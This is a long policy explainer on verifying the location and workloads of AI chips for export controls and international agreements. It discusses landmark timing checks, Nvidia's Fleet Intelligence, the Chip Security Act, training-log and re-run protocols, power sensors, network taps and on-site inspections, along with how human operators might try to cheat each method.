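A registry records where each chip should be. To check whether a chip is there, an authority can send an inspector, ask the owner, or query the chip remotely. Querying the chip requires no travel, and AI chips already contain most of the necessary hardware, so the idea has attracted a lot of interest in Washington.

### Timing a chip's reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A check could go like this:

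1. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the message could have travelled.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms). A round trip of 10 ms allows 5 ms in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. A chip that responds within 10 ms therefore isn't in China, but it could have moved from Malaysia to Singapore, about 300 km away, and the check wouldn't reveal it.

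A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Brass and Aarne imagine two chips registered in Tokyo and use real network timings to a landmark in Osaka. The chip that is still in Tokyo needs 4.665 ms each way, which puts it within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. The other chip, which its owner has resold to a company in Shanghai, needs 24.24 ms each way, which puts it within 4,848 km. That range includes both Shanghai, about 1,400 km from Osaka, and Tokyo, so the slow reply doesn't show that the chip has left Tokyo. An honest owner there with a bad connection could get the same result.

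Bad connections are common because internet traffic doesn't travel in straight lines. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but a message between them might travel 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich. Messages between Seoul and Shanghai take slightly longer on average than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. An authority can therefore clear chips that respond quickly, but it has to investigate the rest some other way.

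The method works best far from forbidden territory. In Kuala Lumpur, a reply in under 19 ms rules out Hainan. In Gdansk, Poland, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, the limit would be 1 ms, and computing the chip's signature could take much of that time.

### Could a smuggled chip answer too quickly?

The danger is that a chip in China replies fast enough to seem closer than it is, since a late reply doesn't help a smuggler. Brass and Aarne worry that smugglers could speed up replies with "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. They estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. But even on a perfectly straight cable from Hainan to Kuala Lumpur, a signal would take 19 ms for the round trip, so the chip couldn't meet a 10 ms limit.

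Private cable is a bigger threat to systems that assume ordinary internet speeds. An unsigned implementation guide with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using real traffic to set a distance limit for each landmark that about 95% of observed connections fall within. This gives tighter circles and fewer false alarms, but an unusually fast line could make a chip look closer than it is.

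Signals travel faster by radio or satellite laser than through fibre, at close to 300,000 km per second. A straight radio link from Hainan would still take almost 13 ms, so the 10 ms limit would hold there too. Using this higher speed for every calculation would make the method safer but less useful. The Tokyo chip's circle would grow from 933 km to 1,400 km, enough to reach the Chinese coast. Brass and Aarne expect that under this stricter assumption the check would often fail to clear chips in permitted locations, perhaps more than half the time.

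Stealing a chip's key would undermine the location check far more than using a faster cable. A smuggler who copied the key could have a cheap computer next to the landmark respond in the chip's place while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract these keys, and a smuggler has that access. They propose recognising each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

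If governments decided they couldn't trust the security of existing chips, replacing them would be slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate secure device beside each existing chip might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

Most AI chips can't run the whole exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. If that processor could answer the timed message alone, the owner could leave it in Malaysia and move the AI chip elsewhere. The timed reply must therefore depend on the AI chip's own key.

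Landmarks need protection too, since whoever controls one can falsify the times it reports. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 km. Using several landmarks with different operators would make this harder, as would keeping them out of countries whose governments might seize them.

The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network. A smuggler can keep a chip offline, and a chip stored in a warehouse can't respond. The registry from the previous section is therefore essential, because an authority can notice a missing response only if it knows which chips should be responding.

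### What have tests shown?

Engineers have used network delay to locate ordinary computers since at least 2004. The unsigned guide cites a 2022 study that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study with similar results in the United States using 450. Country-level checks in Southeast Asia need less precision, but the method would need separate testing on the different networks there.

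Tests on AI chips are more limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a "rudimentary" prototype that already works on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud, so an authority might be able to rent landmark servers instead of building them.

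*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a cloud machine with an AI chip. Reply times between the machine and network probes ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 probes that responded did so in under a millisecond, which was impossible given how far away it was registered. Its operator had registered the wrong location, and the analysis discarded the probe because it disagreed with the others. In a system that relied on a single probe, the same mistake could have cleared a smuggled chip or cast suspicion on one that was where it should be.

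These results make the basic measurement credible. For the security of the cryptographic keys, the test that matters is whether they withstand a smuggler with a few months and a laboratory, and none of these results tested that.

Cost is a weak objection to checking location this way. The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be needed, and that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. Later estimates are higher, at 100 to 500 landmarks costing about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the upper figure is only the price of about 420 H100s at $30,000 each.

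### Satellites, inspectors and signed promises

| Method | Works on a chip that is switched off? | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | No | Copy the chip's key |
| Satellite positioning | No | Send the receiver a false signal |
| On-site audit | Yes, for a basic count | Fill the racks with dummies |
| Live video tour | Yes, for a basic count | Stage or fake the scene |
| Request to return a chip | Yes | Send a different chip with copied labels |
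| Company attestation | Yes | Lie |

GPS can fix a position to within about three metres outdoors, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre. Civilian GPS is also easy to fake, and researchers have built equipment that does this for about $200. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that newer services, such as the authenticated signal from Europe's Galileo satellites, may be harder to fake. Owners would have to install antennas, and a genuine satellite signal still wouldn't prove that the antenna was near the chip. Satellite positioning could be a useful addition to timing-based checks at sites close to a border, where those checks work badly.

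An on-site audit lets an inspector examine much more, but a visit alone doesn't prove the chips are there. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of whoever is guiding them, as well as test the chips and their keys.

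Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill before Congress calls only for "periodic" audits, which needn't be a surprise. An owner with notice could move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrive, which is a serious problem if the aim is to find chips nobody declared. An owner who has smuggled chips out would instead have to fill an empty rack. Borrowed chips would have the wrong keys, so an announced audit can still work if inspectors test the keys. But a few weeks' notice might give the owner time to bring the real chips back, and surprise visits would prevent that at little extra cost.

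Video tours are cheaper than in-person visits. Inspectors can ask staff to open a particular server or hold up a code, which makes it harder to use prepared or AI-generated footage.

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss asking an owner to ship one randomly chosen chip, within 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. Data centres already replace broken chips, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study of Nvidia hardware, so a few requests wouldn't disrupt them much. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might occasionally get a chip back in time, but doing so for every request, through customs and without leaving records, would be much harder.

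A company attestation is the owner's written assurance that the chips are where they should be. It is unrelated to cryptographic attestation. It costs almost nothing, and a false one may give prosecutors grounds for charges. But it provides no evidence independent of the owner, so it mainly deters companies that were already nervous about breaking the law.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own version in December 2025, as an optional tool for managing data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The readings include power use, temperature, memory traffic, the speed of connections between chips, and location (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). The software estimates location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and the estimate could indicate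 which country a chip is in (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*).

The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, was of little use against smuggling while it was voluntary, because a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia began to require it in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

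Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that nobody can calculate what share of the GPUs subject to the new requirement this covers, because Nvidia didn't say how many belong to the companies that must now install the tool. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, and 100,000 is about 0.5% of that total. The total includes chips the requirement was never meant to reach, such as those in the United States, but the tool would still have to cover far more chips to account for most of those exported.

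TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia's announcement disclosed no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits. The tool supports cryptographic proof of identity on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s in the Hao Global smuggling case. For Hopper chips, the location reading seems to depend on software that the owner controls.

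Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. It earns money from the customers it is checking, and a finding of diversion would embarrass it. An independent auditor with access to the same data would be more convincing.

#### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

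His account is second-hand, but later events support it. Within three weeks, Nvidia was requiring foreign customers to use its own location tool, which suggests that the technology is feasible. Critics could more fairly call it untested, if they mean that nobody has published a serious attempt to cheat the system. That justifies a trial in which testers attack a few hundred chips, but country-level checks on the rest needn't wait for it.

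#### Is it a back door?

In 2025, Chinese authorities raised concerns about the security of Nvidia's chips as Congress considered tracking them. Nvidia responded that its chips have no back doors and no "kill switches" that would let someone disable them remotely. Transformer points out that timing a chip's reply requires neither. The timing shows that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the landmark, and the customer's data never leaves the server.

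Nvidia's reply is persuasive about the timing method but doesn't settle every concern about Fleet Intelligence. The tool also sends Nvidia readings of how hard the chips are working, which might interest a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Customers can inspect the program because its code is public, and Nvidia says the program can't switch off or control a chip. But a customer in a country that distrusts the United States may not want to send those readings to an American company. A tool that reported only identity and delay would be easier to accept.

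China's concern is also partly about what other controls might follow location checks. Brass and Aarne discuss chips that would slow down or stop if they couldn't prove their location, and the unsigned guide suggests something similar. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. These controls would bring new risks, and a location check doesn't require any of them. But their supporters make it harder to convince a foreign buyer that the chips will only be tracked.

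### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties sponsored a matching bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. That version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

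That term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Timed replies would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or inventories. Newsroom America also lists company attestations. Rehman notes that one mechanism is enough and that Commerce chooses which. The Act could therefore lead to either a worldwide system of landmarks or a yearly form.

The text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This greatly weakens the industry's objection, since Commerce couldn't demand something that doesn't work. The text also seems to exclude chips that are already abroad, unless someone moves or transfers them again.

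The deadlines in the March version are much longer than in the original bill:

- **One year after enactment:** Commerce must require the basic mechanism. The original deadline was 180 days.
- **One year after enactment:** Commerce must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, or when there are signs of tampering. This was also 180 days.
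- **Two years after enactment:** Commerce must finish assessing stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them, and can decide not to.

If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman thinks this is far too slow and wants people to press Commerce to act earlier. The reporting rule may matter more than the choice of mechanism, because without it BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped responding. Another clause would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every advanced chip exported. Without such a record, BIS would struggle to tell which chips have stopped responding.

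The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026, when the Senate was deadlocked over its own. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the final package. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

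Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed very little. She describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so Commerce could apparently still choose between timing chips' replies to locate them and counting the chips.

### The chip stays, the user changes

None of these methods shows who is using a chip. If a Malaysian data centre replaced a local tenant with a Chinese one, a change that might require a licence, its chips would respond to the landmark just as quickly. BIS would need the data centre's customer records to notice the change.

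The same limit applies to Nvidia's defence of its dealings with Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips that "we've studied all their deployments" and "counted every one". If the count is right, it is good evidence against smuggling, but it does not address the suspicion about rentals.

Checking a chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. A chip in Kuala Lumpur responds to the landmark server in the same way whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending products to shoppers.

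## How can a known data centre's workloads be verified?

Baker and colleagues' approach to verifying what a known site's chips are doing starts with a confidential declaration, in which the operator reports the models, data and code that the chips ran. An inspector then has to check whether the declared workloads are what the operator says they are, and whether they account for all the computing the site did.

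Checking whether an operator's declaration is true requires different evidence from checking whether it is complete. An operator that declares a small model and trains a large one has made a false declaration. If it truthfully declares nine jobs and leaves out a tenth, the declaration is incomplete, and checking the nine more carefully won't reveal the tenth. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating operator will exploit whichever check is weaker, so a strong check for one problem doesn't make up for a weak check for the other.

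| Method | What someone installs | What it records | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Approved firmware, on chips that can enforce it | Signed logs of the chip's work | The chip's design and manufacture |
| Re-running declared work | A small separate cluster | Whether part of a job gives the same result again | The cluster |
| Power and current sensors | Meters on racks, or a probe on each chip | Electrical activity over time | The sensors and the recordings used for comparison |
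| Network taps | Devices on the data cables | Samples or fingerprints of the traffic | The taps, and that no other cables exist |

### Shavit's training log

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, describes an early and detailed protocol. The protocol relies on the fact that a chip taking part in training a model always holds some of that model's current weights in its memory.

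1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the job and copies those weights. In Shavit's example this happens about once every ten days on each chip.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if the weights changed, and puts it where the operator can't alter it. The operator stores the copy itself.
3. The operator also keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints.
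4. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors test it by re-running parts of the training.

Inspectors need to examine only a few chips to catch a large training run, because such a run uses so many. Shavit calculates that if a company owns 100,000 H100s, checking about 60 a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP requires checking about 770 a year. These figures assume that every chip works at its peak speed. Chips are slower in real runs, so those runs use more chips and are easier to catch. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit.

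Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10^25 FLOP. This would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

The protocol depends on the chip keeping accurate logs even though its owner has unlimited physical access to it. Baker and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about whether it can. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit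 argues that most physical attacks leave damage, which the inspectors who read the logs can also look for.

Baker and colleagues describe a broader version of the log, in which chips sign a certificate for every job, naming the code and data behind each result. This would need "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Open-source code for a limited version of these certificates already exists. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute also used chips' confidential-computing features to test a model without exposing it. The pilot is encouraging, but all the participants were cooperating, so it provides little evidence of how the chips would hold up against an owner trying to cheat.

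### Re-running part of a job

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit borrows a method called "proof of learning". The inspectors load one checkpoint, train on the data that the transcript lists next, and compare their result with the following checkpoint. They have to allow for a small gap between the two, because small hardware differences change the result even when the transcript is accurate.

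The test runs on a "trusted cluster". The inspectors provide and secure the chips so that the operator can't rig the test, while the operator controls what leaves the room so that the inspectors can't steal the model. Beforehand, the operator hands over only hashes of its transcript. It supplies the real data inside the room, and the only result released can be "pass" or "fail".

#### How many records to check

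Suppose 1% of an operator's records are false and the inspectors check 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed to find a false record depends mainly on the share of records that are false, and is almost the same whether the operator has 10,000 records or ten million. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if only 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

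The calculation assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a false record, and it takes 600 to reach 95%. Sampling also works badly when only a few records are false. With one false record in 10,000, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest applying tests that need little compute to every part of a run, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights.

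If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 checkpoints, repeating 300 of the segments between them takes 3% of the original compute. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 87 days to do this at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip. If the operator saved 100,000 checkpoints instead, the segments would be shorter and the same 300 checks would take about nine days. But at a terabyte or more per checkpoint, the operator would have to store at least 100 petabytes.

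#### Transcripts that pass but aren't true

A fake transcript that passes the re-run is a more serious problem. Researchers have already fooled the original version of proof of learning, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Baker and colleagues list extra conditions that would make faking harder. The starting weights and the order of the training data should come from a random process that inspectors can verify. The model should also remember the data it saw most recently better than data it hasn't yet seen.

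Fixing the order of the data in advance is one of the better defences, but it doesn't work for much reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes. This is a significant exception, and Shavit acknowledges it, as do Baker and colleagues.

Re-running works for other jobs too. For inference, inspectors can repeat a sample of prompts if someone has stored them. For a physics simulation, they can restart from one saved state and check whether the simulation reaches the next. Cryptocurrency mining is easier still to check, because the output proves that the miner did the work.

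### Does the declared work add up?

None of this helps inspectors find a job that the operator left out of its records. For that, they can use compute accounting, which compares the work the site declared with the work it could have done.

Take a site with 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, over 30 days:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

If the operator declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it still has to explain about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what 2,300 chips would perform working all month. Those chips may have been idle or under repair, the declared jobs may have run inefficiently, or the operator may have run a job it didn't declare.

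The size of the remainder depends heavily on the assumed speed.

| Useful speed per chip | What the site could do | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s (10% lower) | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s (10% higher) | 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

A 10% error in the speed changes the remainder by 44%. That error is about 10^24 FLOP a month, so a hidden job of that size could go undetected. Over twelve months the hidden work would total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for the most closely regulated models. This kind of accounting can catch an operator that secretly uses half its site, but it is not much use against one that secretly uses a tenth over a long period.

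A 10% error is also optimistic. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. They describe three ways to narrow it down:

- **Count active chip-hours.** The inspectors use electricity meters to find out how long the chips were busy, and ask whether well-written versions of the declared jobs should have taken that long. An honest operator with slow code would look suspicious, so Baker and colleagues suggest helping it to improve the code.
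- **Estimate operations from energy.** The inspectors convert power use into an amount of computing. The conversion depends on the type of work, the temperature and the chip's clock speed, among other things.
- **Match the pattern.** The inspectors check whether the power draw rises and falls over time as it should for the declared job.

### Power and current sensors

Several papers have reported false-positive rates for detecting training from power use since Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had. The most relevant to declared work is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Earlier experiments taught a classifier to recognise training. Kimpson instead recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and built a monitor that raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to guess in advance how an operator might disguise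 training.

The permitted activities were inference and idling. Kimpson then hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts he scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

That is a very good result for one chip, although the test model had only 168 million parameters and the operator didn't adapt its tricks to the detector. If every chip in a 10,000-chip site gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. Since a hidden frontier run would use thousands of chips, inspectors could probably ignore alarms from single chips and investigate only when many went off together, but nobody has tested this on a large cluster.

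The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice. But if an operator runs training while the inspectors are making the recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test for this by running a known training job and checking whether it sets off the alarm, but Kimpson found that this test doesn't reveal every kind of corruption in the recordings. Inspectors would do better to control the chip themselves while making the recordings.

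Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe on each chip would need protection against tampering, and probably a continuous presence on site. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' weights and users' text, so the operator would want the probe's recordings to stay in the building.

A single meter for the whole site would be cheaper and more private, but it would give inspectors less information. The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues assumes that power supplies and any energy storage pass the chips' power pattern through to the meter unchanged. Large batteries that smooth a site's demand would break that assumption, even if the site installed them to help the electricity company.

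### Network taps

Chips working on one job exchange data constantly, so an inspector who could read that data would learn a lot about the job. Baker and colleagues consider tapping the connections at several levels. Links between individual chips carry terabytes per second and use proprietary designs, so adding a tap would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Traffic between servers is nearer 100 gigabytes per second, which is more manageable but would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep a random sample or analyse the data on the spot. They describe reconstructing the program from the captured data as "an unsolved problem".

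The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is related to the tap but more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK research agency ARIA, describes a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip and carries out agreed checks, such as comparing the chip's memory with the declared job or limiting which other chips it can connect to. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions for new chips and versions that owners could add to existing hardware. One proposed enclosure destroys the chip if someone tries to open it, so an operator would want to be very sure that it would not destroy the chip by accident.

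Cankaya and colleagues put their device at the edge of the data centre, where traffic enters and leaves. It hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which re-runs the work behind it. The device also rewrites parts of each data packet and changes its timing, to remove places where an operator could hide a message.

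In this design, each side relies only on components that it can monitor itself. An optical splitter on the line to the inspectors lets the operator see everything they receive and confirm that it is only hashes. The two sides do not have to trust the same processor, which matters because rival governments may never agree that any chip is free of back doors.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, and they leave the re-running to other researchers. They estimate that a demonstration version would take a small team a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. Someone would also have to make sure that there are no other cables and that nobody carries out a disk.

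Network equipment can also be used in a simpler way, to make large training runs impractical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connection can carry text, so the chips can answer users' questions, but it can't carry the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors only have to check the wiring and never see the customer's code. The limit would have to be strict, though, because distributed training methods keep reducing how often separate clusters need to exchange updates.

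### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors have to confirm that the sensors are on the right cables and that the seals are intact. They can also count chips, install cameras, and compare the operator's list of jobs with its electricity bills, none of which requires new technology. Shavit adds that an operator that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove the storage drives and send the selected servers to a neutral site.

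Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for decades. The IAEA uses cameras that reveal whether anyone has tampered with them, and it checks a facility against its plans, including during construction, so that nobody can build a hidden room or an extra pipe. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room might contain another cluster. Officials from the host country have stayed with nuclear inspectors throughout their visits to protect secrets.

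Past activity is harder to detect at a data centre than at a nuclear site. Nuclear material leaves traces that a swab can pick up long after the work has stopped, but a chip that trained a forbidden model in March and served a chatbot in April may contain nothing from March. Inspectors therefore learn far more from visiting a data centre if logs or sensors have been running since the previous visit.

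Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors make routine visits to declared plants to confirm what goes on there. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on that country's territory. No state had done so by the mid-2020s, more than 25 years after the convention took effect. Unlike a routine visit, a challenge is a public accusation, and governments have evidently preferred to raise their suspicions in other ways.

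For known data centres, frequent short-notice visits to randomly chosen sites would make more sense than challenge visits, which require one party to accuse another. Shavit cites a precedent in the START nuclear treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Challenge visits would still be worth keeping in reserve, mainly for undeclared sites.

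An AI agreement couldn't simply copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on protecting secrets, which let the host of a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off its computer systems. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples after that, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to inspect the computers themselves.

### One developer or many tenants

All these methods are easier to use at a site where one developer runs its own models. Such a site runs relatively few large jobs, the developer can declare them all, and the secrets at risk are its own. If inspectors need recordings of the permitted work, they can make them in a few supervised sessions. However, the developer also controls every record on the site, which is a drawback.

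In a shared cloud data centre, the provider usually doesn't know what code its customers run, so the customers would have to declare it themselves. Shavit's protocol would also require transcripts from small customers, because inspectors can't tell from one chip's share of the weights whether it came from a large run or a small one. They therefore need the transcript for any chip they pick. A start-up that rented eight chips for an afternoon might have to produce records of its work months later.

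Protecting other customers' confidential data is a bigger obstacle. A hospital might be analysing patient records in the next rack, and it never agreed to an inspection of another customer's AI model. Hashes help because the inspectors receive no readable data until they request a particular record. But if a customer uses confidential computing, a tap inside the cluster captures only encrypted data, and the inspectors would need the customer's keys. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only on chips that the operator supervises, or not using confidential computing in normal operation. A cloud provider would find it hard to persuade customers to accept the second option.

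Mixed workloads also make the sensors less useful. Kimpson's monitor flags anything that isn't in its recordings as suspicious. That is reasonable when a chip has three permitted uses, but it would raise alarms almost constantly in a data hall where new customers bring new programs every day.

The practical way to verify a shared data centre's workloads is probably to separate its largest customers from the rest. Baker and colleagues want to verify only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes most cloud customers. A provider could put its few very large customers in their own part of the hall, with separate power and network connections, and inspectors could treat that part like a developer's own site. For the other customers, the provider could limit the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose. These limits wouldn't suit every customer,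 but they would let inspectors rule out a large training run without looking at anyone's work.

If the inspectors found a violation, they would still have to decide whether to blame the provider or the customer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that a provider that fails to report one it should have noticed becomes a suspect itself.

### What could start now

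Scher and Thiergart said in November 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately, but that the vast majority of the other approaches first needed years of research. They thought bandwidth limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and that one version of the flexHEG could be ready to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. In their view, more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can briefly look at the code have much less to infer from power readings.

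Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They say whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, but expect that determined states could get around the chip-based, network and sensor methods until research has advanced substantially. They list unsolved problems for each method and say most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

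Sensors have advanced the most since then, but tests on real hardware have used eight chips or fewer. The trusted cluster deserves more attention, because Shavit's protocol, the network taps and the accounting methods all require a place to re-run or analyse an operator's work without exposing it.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best available attackers try to defeat the equipment before mass-producing it. Some preparation needs neither a treaty nor new hardware. Shavit proposed in 2023 that willing companies let non-profits and government bodies practise inspecting the chips in their data centres, which would at least show how long a visit takes and what it costs.

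## Can undeclared data centres be found?

Every check in the last section requires inspectors to know where the data centre is. Suppose a country declares a million H100s, and inspectors account for every hour of their use. If the country has another 32,000 in an undeclared building, it can still train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, even though the inspectors' reports are accurate. As Koopmanschap and Barten put it, if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only the compute that actors choose to show.

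Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which include no method of finding hidden sites. They expect detection to fail before other parts of a regime, but they don't conclude that most research should go into it, because progress on detection may be harder to make. A chip registry would keep new chips from disappearing, but it wouldn't solve the problem for chips that companies have already sold.

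### What shows from outside

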